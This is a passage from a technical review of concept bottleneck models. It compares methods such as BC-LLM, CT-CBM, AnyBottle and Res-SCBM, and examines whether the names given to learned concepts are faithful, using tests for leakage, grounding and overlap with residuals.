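In another experiment, Feng and colleagues generated an artificial outcome from five facts in hospital notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was retired, so the correct concepts were known. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that used the five true concepts, and it identified more of those concepts than competing methods did.

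They also used BC-LLM to add four concepts from doctors' notes to a hospital's model for predicting which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The model's chance of ranking a readmitted patient above one who wasn't readmitted rose from 60% to 64% (confidence interval 58% to 70%). Four clinicians rated the concepts' relevance at an average of 2.5 out of 3, and no other method scored above 2.1.

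### Adding concepts until the residual stops helping

With BC-LLM, the user must choose the number of concepts in advance. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a residual to decide how many are needed. Their method, CT-CBM, converts a trained text classifier into a concept bottleneck model.

1. Have a small language model list the topics of each text. Group similar topics and name each group, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities".
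2. Give each concept a direction, equal to the average embedding of texts that contain it minus the average of those that don't.
3. Score each concept by importance times identifiability. Importance is how strongly its direction lines up with the parts of the embedding that drive the classifier's predictions. Identifiability is how well the direction detects the concept in other texts.
4. Start with enough high-scoring concepts to cover 99% of the texts, drawn from different clusters of concepts that tend to occur together.
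5. Train one model on these concepts alone and another with a residual layer that reads the full embedding.
6. If the first model reaches 95% of the second's accuracy, stop and discard the residual. Otherwise, add the next concept from each cluster and return to step 5.

The residual therefore determines when to stop adding concepts, but not which concept to add next. The importance score is based on the original classifier and does not change as the list grows, so a near-duplicate of a concept already on the list can still rank highly. Only the clusters help keep near-duplicates out. Without them, the list for one set of news articles grew from 12 concepts to 19, and the list for film genres from 14 to 24.

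The identifiability test also favours common concepts. It labels the top-scoring half of the texts as containing the concept. If only 10% really contain it, even a perfect ranking gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, so the F1 score (their harmonic mean) is 0.33.

With BERT, a standard text classifier, CT-CBM needed 12 to 18 concepts on five datasets, while two competing methods used 41 to 78. On four of the datasets, its accuracy was at most half a point below the original classifier's. On the fifth, medical abstracts, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 56.7%, about 90% of the original. The 95% rule presumably allowed this drop because it compares the concepts with the residual model, which must also have done worse than the original classifier.

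### An agent that adds and removes concepts

In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to manage the concept bank of an image classifier. CLIP scores each concept separately for each class. To score "whiskers" for the class "cat", the method gives CLIP's text encoder eight learned vectors followed by the class name and the concept.

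The agent trains this model on a few images per class and averages each concept's scores over a validation set to find which classes the concept supports. It then applies two rules.

- A concept is redundant if it supports no class, or if it supports the same classes as another concept to nearly the same degree. In the second case, the agent keeps the concept with the larger total score.
- The bank is insufficient if some class has no supporting concept or has exactly the same ones as another class. The agent asks GPT-4o for features that distinguish such classes, and selects among them with the method of Yan and colleagues.

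The process stops when every class has its own combination of concepts. On CIFAR-10, this took four rounds and left nine concepts. During those rounds, the agent found that it could not separate cats from dogs, cars from trucks or birds from aeroplanes. Compared with the initial concept bank, the final one raised accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100 and the flower dataset, and lowered it slightly on the food dataset.

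These accuracies are weak evidence about the concepts, because the text for every score includes the class name. CLIP can recognise many classes from their names alone, so "cat" could account for most of the score whatever word follows it.

GPT-4o also checks every pair of class and concept, and the model ignores positive scores for pairs that GPT-4o labels unrelated. Without this check, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 74.6% to 77.0%, but the interpretability score fell from 79.3% to 39.6%. GPT-4-turbo produces that score by checking whether the concepts fit the facts about a class and trying to guess the class from them. Much of the reported gain in interpretability therefore comes from GPT-4o removing pairs that GPT-4-turbo, a closely related model, would have marked as wrong.

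### AnyBottle: learning from a teacher's attention

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao et al., October 2026) returns to choosing unnamed directions by the error they remove, and names them only at the end. AnyBottle starts with a teacher, a small neural network that classifies images from their embeddings without explanation. The student is a linear classifier that predicts from a growing list of concepts.

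The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 directions, trained on image patch embeddings. The entry cᵢⱼ is the strongest activation of concept j in any patch of image i, and the column cⱼ holds these values for all images. The matrix Y holds the teacher's class scores, with one row per image.

1. Fit the teacher's scores as closely as possible by least squares, using the chosen concepts and a constant. The remainder is R = Y − C W, where C contains the columns of the chosen concepts and a column of ones, and W contains the fitted weights.
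2. Take the 200 images with the longest rows in R, where the concepts explain the teacher worst.
3. In each of these images, find up to ten patches that matter to the teacher but not to the student. For the teacher, the gradient of the correct class's score shows which patches matter. For the student, each concept's contribution counts towards the patch where the concept is strongest.
4. List the five unused concepts that are most active in those patches. Discard any that appear for fewer than three images. Rank the rest by δ · log(1 + n), where n is the number of images and δ the average activation, and keep the top 30.
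5. Score each concept on this shortlist by sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, and add the one with the highest score.
6. Retrain the student and return to step 1, unless a stopping rule applies.

The first concept is an exception, because AnyBottle chooses it from the whole pool. On four of the six image datasets, AnyBottle instead starts with one concept per class.

Each entry of the vector cⱼᵀR corresponds to one class and measures how closely the concept's activations follow what is still missing from that class's scores. Adding concept j to the list while keeping the other weights fixed reduces the squared error by sⱼ². This is the matching-pursuit rule with images in place of embedding dimensions.

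### Nearest word or largest correction

That change can reverse the choice. Suppose a classifier for one species of tern has the residual weights (3, 1) in a two-dimensional embedding space. The first dimension measures how grey the back is, which hardly varies between photographs, and the second measures how forked the tail is, which varies a lot. The candidate concepts are "grey back" = (1, 0) and "forked tail" = (0, 1).

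| Photograph | Embedding | Missing score | Still missing after "grey back" | Still missing after "forked tail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 1) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.1, −1) | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 1) | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | (−0.1, −1) | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

"Grey back" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the residual weights and "forked tail" only 0.32, so a nearest-word search returns "grey back". But adding "grey back" lowers the total squared error only from 4.36 to 4.00, and increases the error on photographs 2 and 3. Adding "forked tail" instead lowers the total to 0.36. AnyBottle scores "grey back" at 0.6 and "forked tail" at 2, so it would choose "forked tail".

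The score divides by the full length of cⱼ, so it can be too low for a concept that overlaps with earlier ones. The rescaled rule of Chattopadhyay and colleagues would correct for this.

### How much the selection matters

Stammer and colleagues compared the full method with a version that adds concepts at random. The gaps in the table are differences from the teacher's accuracy, in percentage points.

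| Dataset | Concepts, full method | Gap | Concepts, random choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On the first five datasets, both versions ended about 0.1 points below the teacher on average, but careful selection produced a list less than half as long. On skin lesions, however, the two lists were about equally long, and the selected one was 9.5 points more accurate. The selected concepts were also more coherent on average, meaning that the patches that activated each one had more in common.

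AnyBottle used fewer concepts than Res-CBM, Label-free CBM and two other methods on all but one dataset. Each method had its own image encoder and teacher, so only the gaps between each method and its teacher are comparable.

The student learns which concepts it needs from the teacher, so a poor teacher limits the student's accuracy. In one test on sentences from medical abstracts, the teacher was only about 28% accurate. AnyBottle reached 43.8%, while a linear classifier on all the autoencoder's directions reached 70.9%. If the teacher relies on a misleading cue, such as the background, AnyBottle will search for a concept that reproduces that cue.

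### Naming last

In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues name each chosen direction using an agent called MAIA, which tests its guesses. They argue that looking up a name with a single CLIP similarity comparison would miss exactly what the concept covers. If a direction responds to photographs of red apples, for example, similarity alone may not show whether the colour or the shape matters.

1. A vision-language model receives a description of the images that activate the direction most.
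2. It proposes an explanation and writes a short program to test it. The program can generate new images or edit existing ones, for example by changing the colour, replacing the texture or cropping out the background.
3. The program measures how strongly the direction responds to each new image.
4. The model revises its explanation and runs more tests, for up to 25 rounds. It then gives a label, a description and its confidence.

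This is too expensive for all 8,192 directions, which could take over 200,000 rounds. The 34 concepts for the everyday classes need at most 850. (The 447 for skin lesions could still need about 11,000.)

The names can still be wrong. MAIA called one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several images that activated it seem to show a chainsaw handle. The direction responds to a consistent shape, but the name is too specific. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name. As in HybridCBM, a wrong name would not affect any prediction.

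### Stopping rules and costs

| Method | What scores a concept | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| Text bottleneck model | GPT-4's answers | After 30 rounds |
| BC-LLM | A language model's answers | After five passes through a list of fixed length |
| CT-CBM | Detectors trained on a language model's labels | When the concepts reach 95% of the accuracy with a residual |
| Jiang and colleagues' agent | CLIP, with GPT-4o's veto | When every class has its own combination of concepts |
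| AnyBottle | A sparse autoencoder on features from a version of CLIP | When any of four conditions holds |

AnyBottle stops searching when no candidate scores high enough, when the student comes within 0.1 points of the teacher's accuracy, when neither accuracy nor the share of the teacher's scores explained has improved for 10 or 20 rounds, or when the search reaches a limit of 300 or 500 rounds. It then returns to the list that had the best accuracy on the validation images.

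A fixed number of rounds, like Res-CBM's fixed number of residual vectors, does not show whether the list is complete. Jiang and colleagues' stopping rule ignores accuracy, so it can stop while the model still misclassifies many images. Comparing accuracies is more informative but sensitive to chance. For the dog breeds, AnyBottle had 700 validation images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.14 points, more than the tolerance. The student matched the teacher on those images but was 1.8 points worse on the test images. The check in text bottleneck models is even coarser because it uses 100 texts, so each text changes accuracy by a full point on a classification task.

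Using a language model to score concepts ties each score to the concept's name, because the model answers the question that defines the concept. The main risk is a wrong answer, whereas a learned vector can drift away from its nearest word. GPT-4's scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings for restaurant reviews but only 0.31 for fake news, partly because GPT-4 had to judge concepts such as "fact checking" without looking anything up.

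Getting these answers also takes many language model queries. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) and *ClinStructor* (2025) both criticise text bottleneck models for being practical only on datasets of about 250 texts. The number of queries BC-LLM makes grows with the number of examples times the number of concepts (K) times the number of passes. The readmission study, with 1,000 patients, needs about 20,000 queries, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would need 32 million with five concepts. Text bottleneck models and BC-LLM also need the language model for every new prediction.

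CT-CBM and the agent of Jiang and colleagues need a language model only while building the classifier. The agent's veto takes one question per pair of class and concept, or about 40,000 questions for 200 bird species and as many concepts. Jiang and colleagues had CLIP preselect the pairs to reduce the number of questions, but the agent then needed so many more rounds that the total work increased. AnyBottle's search needs no language model at all when it classifies images, and each round trains only a small linear classifier.

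## Tests of whether the names are true

HybridCBM and AnyBottle attach names after training, so their accuracy cannot show that a name is wrong. Even in models that score images on the words themselves, accuracy is weak evidence that the names are true. An experiment first suggested this in 2023, a proof followed in 2024, and by 2026 several research groups were testing concepts separately from the classes they predict.

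### Why random concepts work

In 2023, Yan, Wang and colleagues classified birds as accurately with random English words as with GPT-3's descriptions. Tapli and colleagues have since reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, both with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law. One model's top concepts for a photograph included "jurisprudentes" and "fifth".

*VLG-CBM* contains the proof. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w reads embeddings of d dimensions. Replace the embedding with its scores on k random directions, and train a new linear classifier on those scores to imitate the old one. The expected squared difference between the two classifiers' outputs is at most

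λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. With 1,024-dimensional embeddings, 512 random concepts halve this limit.

Real datasets usually need fewer than d random concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues consider embeddings that have d dimensions but vary along only m independent directions, for which m random concepts are enough. For example, suppose every embedding has the form (a, b, a + b), so that two numbers determine all three. The random concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −1) give the scores s = 2a + b and t = b − a. A classifier can recover a as (s − t)/3 and b as t + a, so it can compute anything from the scores that it could have computed from the embedding.

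When the embeddings lie on a curved surface, random projections still roughly preserve the distances between points, by a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface but only with the logarithm of d. Undoing the projection may in this case take a non-linear classifier.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. They drew random concept vectors, froze them and trained only a linear classifier on the scores. As they added vectors, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the original features with less error. Models with the same number of real concepts, taken from ConceptNet, GPT-3.5 or the annotated image collection Broden, were only marginally more accurate. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs.

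Tapli and colleagues attribute the problem to such models being equivalent to linear probes. They therefore compute the concept scores with a small network with a non-linear step in the middle. The model is then no longer equivalent to a linear probe, but random words may still be informative. CLIP gives different images different scores for "jurisprudentes", and a network trained to reproduce those scores will reproduce the differences too.

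### Limiting the concepts behind each prediction

*VLG-CBM* addresses this problem by comparing models only when each prediction uses the same small number of concepts, usually five. A penalty during training sets most of the final layer's weights to zero, and the "number of effective concepts" counts the concepts still in use.

A rough calculation shows why limiting the number of concepts per prediction hurts random concepts. Five random directions capture about 0.5% of the squared length of a weight vector in 1,024 dimensions, and even the best five of 10,000 capture only about 7%. A word that truly describes the class should do much better. With five concepts per prediction, VLG-CBM was between 4.27 and 51.09 points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks. Averaged over several limits, its smallest lead shrank to 0.45 points, so much of the difference between methods disappears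 when predictions can use more concepts. PCBM-ReD describes every image with at least 650 phrases, far too many for this comparison to be informative.

Limiting the number of effective concepts makes accuracy better evidence that the concepts are useful, but it does not test whether their names are true. A good crow detector mislabelled "a loud caw" would still count as one effective concept and raise accuracy.

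Another weakness of VLG-CBM's training labels is that they contain class information before training begins. To label a photograph, the method uses its object detector to check only for the concepts that a language model listed for that photograph's class. A concept listed only for crows can therefore never receive a positive label on a photograph of a gull, even if the picture shows it.

### A dataset with known answers

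Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness without mentioning the class. Let f(x) be the features of image x, c the true concepts in it and π the function that turns features into concept scores. They call π faithful if it minimises

E[ L(π(f(x)), c) ],

the expected error L of the scores on images from the task itself. A faithful score equals, on average, the probability that the concept is present. The definition asks for the best detector that the chosen type of function allows, so a faithful detector may still be poor if the features barely register the concept.

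Checking whether the names are true requires true concept labels. The synthetic dataset Elements has them because a program draws its images. Each image in the test shows one object, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept detectors on labels from several sources, then classified the images in two ways. One classifier learned its weights from the concept scores, as usual. The other used the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, which works only if the score for "red" measures red.

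| Source of the concept labels | Agreement with those labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned weights | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, another image encoder | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, VLG-CBM's object detector | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
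| True labels on abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The learned classifiers were almost perfect in every row. The detectors trained on CLIP's labels were right about the concepts only 56% of the time and identified 54% of the objects under the correct rule. Under the same rule, the detectors trained on Grounding DINO's labels did little better than random guessing, which is right once in 36 times.

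Concept accuracy can be misleading here. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there must be at least ten concepts, and each image has three of them. A detector that always output "no" would be right at least 70% of the time. This explains how Grounding DINO's detectors could reach 0.85 and still be useless for telling objects apart. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts.

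Concept accuracy also depends on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". In another test, detectors trained on images of several objects that all shared a concept were applied to single objects. Their concept accuracy was only 0.70, yet the correct rule reached 0.99, probably because their scores were too low to count as "yes" but still highest for the right concepts. The correct rule is therefore the more informative measure, and it puts DINOv3 well ahead of CLIP even though their concept accuracies are almost equal.

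The experiment is also relevant to finding names by similarity. The researchers compared each detector's vector with one trained on the full set of true labels. The detectors trained on noisy labels were 98% accurate, but their average cosine similarity to these reference vectors was 0.02. Those trained on images of several objects were 70% accurate and had a similarity of 0.97. Two vectors can therefore classify images in the same way while pointing in unrelated directions, which is an extreme form of the ambiguity that affects nearest-word searches.

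### Why systematic errors do more harm

CLIP's labels and the noisy labels led to very different detectors, although the detectors fitted both sets of labels about equally well. The detectors differed because the errors in the two sets affect different images.

Suppose c̃(x) is the label a model such as CLIP gives to an image and c\*(x) is the true one. After a linear detector has fitted the labels c̃ as well as it can, the slope of its true error is proportional to

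E[ (c̃(x) − c\*(x)) · fⱼ(x) ]

for each feature fⱼ. If this is zero for every feature, the detector is also the best one for the true labels. That happens when the labels are correct, or when their errors have no correlation with the features.

Suppose half of 100 photographs show water, and a feature is 1 for those with water and −1 for the rest. If a labeller wrongly reports a boat in 20 of the water scenes, the average above is 20/100 = 0.2, and the detector learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. If ten of the false boats are in water scenes and ten in dry ones, the average is (10 − 10)/100 = 0, and the detector doesn't learn to associate water with boats, but it will report boats somewhat too often.

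Randomly flipped labels don't quite meet this condition. A flip always lowers the label of an image that has the concept and raises the label of an image without it, so the errors depend on the concept. They still do little harm. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. A detector that learns these averages is less confident than it should be, but it ranks the images correctly and scores them on the correct side of 0.5.

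Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between each labeller's errors and the features, and preferring the labeller with the lowest value. On Elements, the averages were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. This is the reverse of their order under the correct rule, so the metric doesn't seem reliable for choosing between labellers, though it can detect systematic errors. It also requires true concept labels for at least some images.

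### From coloured shapes to photographs

Elements shows that a model can classify perfectly with concepts that are mostly wrong, but not how often this happens with photographs. CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from natural images, so geometric shapes on a white background are unfamiliar to both. The classes are also unusually easy to separate, which lets the learned classifier compensate for almost any error.

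Two further results suggest that the causes also occur in photographs. For the first 50 bird attributes, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had many significant correlations with the image features, while errors from random flips had few. Schmalwasser and colleagues also examined concepts learned from one set of images and applied to another, as in the last row of the table. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and computed 2(1 − 2ε) from its error rate ε. This measure is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier makes no errors. It can be computed without concept labels for the new images, and its correlation with the loss in concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 for the birds and Broden.

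*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares automatic labels with human ones. Other models' results are uneven, as LLaVA's were. On the birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, while CLIP had 53% and 58%. On photographs of celebrities, Grounding DINO's precision was only 56% and its recall 54%. If the study followed VLG-CBM in asking only about each species' own concepts, that could partly explain Grounding DINO's high scores on the birds, where all images of a species share the same labels.

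In a later study, Debole and colleagues used the same vocabulary for every model and measured concepts by AUC, the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Images | Human labels for all training images | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | 340 human-labelled images with CLIP's embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
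| Celebrities | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Skin lesions | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Birds | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Label-free CBM's concept scores for the birds were slightly worse than guessing, but it predicted classes almost as well as the model with human labels (F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.69). On the celebrities, where the task was to predict gender, it predicted classes better than that model (0.99 against 0.96), although its concepts were much worse.

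The last column shows the Gaussian-process method, which spreads a few human labels to similar images. The 340 labelled images made up between 0.7% and 7% of each training set. CLIP's embeddings evidently contain much information about these concepts that comparing them with a phrase misses. A correct name for a missing concept may therefore produce poor scores if the model computes them from the name's text embedding.

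### Whether a concept score looks in the right place

A concept score can agree with human labels and still depend on the wrong part of the image. A detector for "leg" may respond to the rest of the cat, since cats in photographs usually have legs. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, tested for this on six datasets with marked concept regions. They found the point in the image that contributed most to each concept score, centred a window of 90 × 90 pixels on it, and counted a hit if the window touched the marked region for that concept. This test is lenient, since the window covers about 16% of the 224 × 224 pixel images that CLIP normally takes.

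On the birds, the four models without human concept labels scored between 22.4% and 34.3%. VLG-CBM scored lowest, although its training labels come from an object detector that draws boxes. The best model with human concept labels but no regions reached 56.2%.

Yan and colleagues then trained their own model, EA-CBM, on the marked regions. The training rewards high scores inside the region and low scores outside it. It also blurs parts of the image and requires the score for "leg", for example, to fall more when the leg is blurred than when another part is. EA-CBM's hit rate on the birds was 98.4%, and removing the region training from a comparable run cut it to 17.8%. Class accuracy changed only from 85.9% to 86.2% and agreement with the concept labels hardly moved, so neither of these usual measures would have revealed that the model was no longer using the right part of the bird.

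Marking regions on 5% of the training images was enough for the model to beat every competing model's hit rate on all six datasets. But location is only part of a concept's meaning, so a score for "red crown" that depends on the crown might still respond to its shape rather than its color. Concepts such as "flying" also have no single region to mark.

### Measuring leakage

A concept score can leak class information even when it gives the correct yes-or-no label for every image. If a model predicts "young" with a probability of 0.93 for most men and 0.97 for most women, both scores mean "yes", but a classifier can use the difference to infer gender.

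*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures leakage as follows.

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them.
3. Record how much better the second classifier does. Count it as zero if it does worse.
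4. Repeat for every ℓ, average the gains, and scale the result so that 1 is the maximum.

A few concepts with almost no relation to the class should predict it badly. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the class well, the scores must contain other information, called leakage. On the celebrity images, leakage was 0.41 with human labels, 0.53 for Label-free CBM and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. On the computer-generated shapes, it was 0.64 for Label-free CBM and 0.06 for VLG-CBM, but VLG-CBM also predicted the class poorly there.

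The leakage measure can miss concept scores that contain the wrong information in a normal amount. On the birds, Label-free CBM had a leakage of only 0.01, even though it classifies them well with concept scores that barely relate to the concept labels. The measure detects only class information beyond what the true attribute values contain, and the annotated attributes identify the species so precisely that a model's scores can hardly contain more.

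### When the residual repeats known concepts

Because a residual can overlap with the named concepts, methods that name it may present an old concept as a discovery.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, measured this overlap by changing one part of a model at a time. They replaced an image's predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of another random image, and then randomised the residual. The table shows class accuracy on the birds, whose full attribute list leaves nothing for a residual to add.

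| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Plain residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Penalty on correlation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Penalty on mutual information | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

With a plain residual, swapping in the concepts of a different bird lowered accuracy by only four points, but randomising the residual destroyed accuracy. The residual had learned its own version of the attributes, and the classifier relied on that version.

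The penalties discourage overlap between the residual and the concepts during training. Correlation captures only linear relationships, whereas mutual information captures any statistical dependence. Zabounidis and colleagues estimated mutual information by training a network to predict the residual from the concepts. The mutual information penalty worked far better, though it lowered accuracy by three points. Accuracy with the wrong concepts was still 0.19, well above the 0.005 expected from guessing among 200 species.

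Methods for naming residuals mostly rely on weaker safeguards. OpenCBM and HybridCBM only separate the residual from the known concepts by angle, but concepts separated this way can still have scores that vary together across images. For example, the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet a photograph with the embedding (1, 1) scores the same on both, and so does one with the embedding (−1, −1). "Yellow breast" and "yellow belly" could behave similarly, because many birds have both or neither. Res-CBM's training order reduces overlap on images that the words already classify well, but not on images where the words fail because CLIP's scores are poor.

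In that last case, adding "yellow belly" to a list that contains "yellow breast" might raise accuracy just by giving the classifier a second, slightly different measurement of the same thing. To check, one could predict the new concept's scores from the old ones across many images. If the predictions are nearly perfect, the new concept adds little information that the old ones lacked.

### What interventions show

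Marcou and colleagues published Res-SCBM in October 2026 to make residuals respond when a user corrects a concept. Their model treats the concept scores and the residual variables as jointly normally distributed and learns how they vary together. For one concept and one residual variable, a correction changes the residual's expected value by

(covariance / variance of the concept score) × (corrected score − predicted score).

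If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, the residual rises by 1.5 when the user raises the concept score by 3. An additional training loss penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong class after all the concepts are replaced with their true values and the residual is updated in this way.

To test the model on incomplete lists, the researchers removed most of the concepts from two datasets. They kept 22 of the 112 attributes in a bird dataset and 9 of the 85 in a dataset of 50 animal classes.

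| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Same design without a residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

The residual recovered most of the lost accuracy, but not necessarily by representing the missing concepts. On the animals, Res-SCBM beat a classifier given the true values of the nine remaining concepts, so its residual must contain information beyond them. On the birds, Res-SCBM reached only 68.2%, while the true values of the 22 remaining concepts would have given 84.9%. Its gain of 19 points could in principle come entirely from better information about those 22 concepts. But accuracy rose above 90% after the researchers corrected all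 22, so the residual did hold some additional information.

The extra loss mattered most when the residual had many variables. With 500 variables and no extra loss, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy. Adding the loss made the model respond to corrections about as strongly as it did with 20 variables.

These tests show that a prediction depends on a concept, but not that the concept's score measures what its name describes. An intervention overwrites the score, so the new value is the same whether the original detector was good or bad. The tests can also mislead about dependence. In the experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues, supplying the true concepts raised the plain residual model's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.93, although supplying false ones hardly affected the model.

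Interventions could test a name if people labelled the images for it. For a new concept called "nectar", one could replace the concept's scores with human judgements of whether nectar is visible. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the scores had measured something else. Shang and colleagues' two examples, "nectar" and "rough", have no such labels.

### Hiding a concept and looking for it

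The shortened lists would also allow a more direct test. A researcher who removes 90 attributes from the bird dataset knows exactly which concepts are missing, and so can check whether a naming method finds them. Marcou and colleagues don't name their residual variables, and leave the discovery of missing concepts to future work. The papers that introduced Res-CBM, OpenCBM, HybridCBM, PCBM-ReD and AnyBottle don't report such a test either.

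The closest results concern easier or different problems than finding a concept in the residual of an image classifier. CLIP-Dissect recovered the names of neurons that a network had learned from labelled classes, and BC-LLM recovered some of the five facts behind an artificial outcome in hospital notes.

Such a test might run as follows.

1. Remove a group of related attributes, such as all the belly colours, from the concept bank.
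2. Train the model with a residual on the remaining concepts.
3. Run the naming method with a candidate bank that includes the removed attributes.
4. Score new images on each name it returns, and compare the scores with the human labels for the removed attributes.
5. Repeat the procedure with nothing removed.

Comparing scores in step 4 is fairer than requiring the exact words, because "golden underside" would be a good answer if the missing concept were "yellow belly". Some failures would also be excusable. If belly colour is removed but breast colour remains on the list and nearly determines it, the classifier hardly needs the removed concept. Since all images of a species share the same attribute labels, two attributes that occur in exactly the same species can't be distinguished in this dataset.

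Step 5 would show how often a method reports a missing concept when there is none. The true values of all 112 attributes identify every bird species, but models still misclassify more than a quarter of the photographs because they predict the attributes imperfectly. A method that searches for whatever reduces these errors would probably still return new words.
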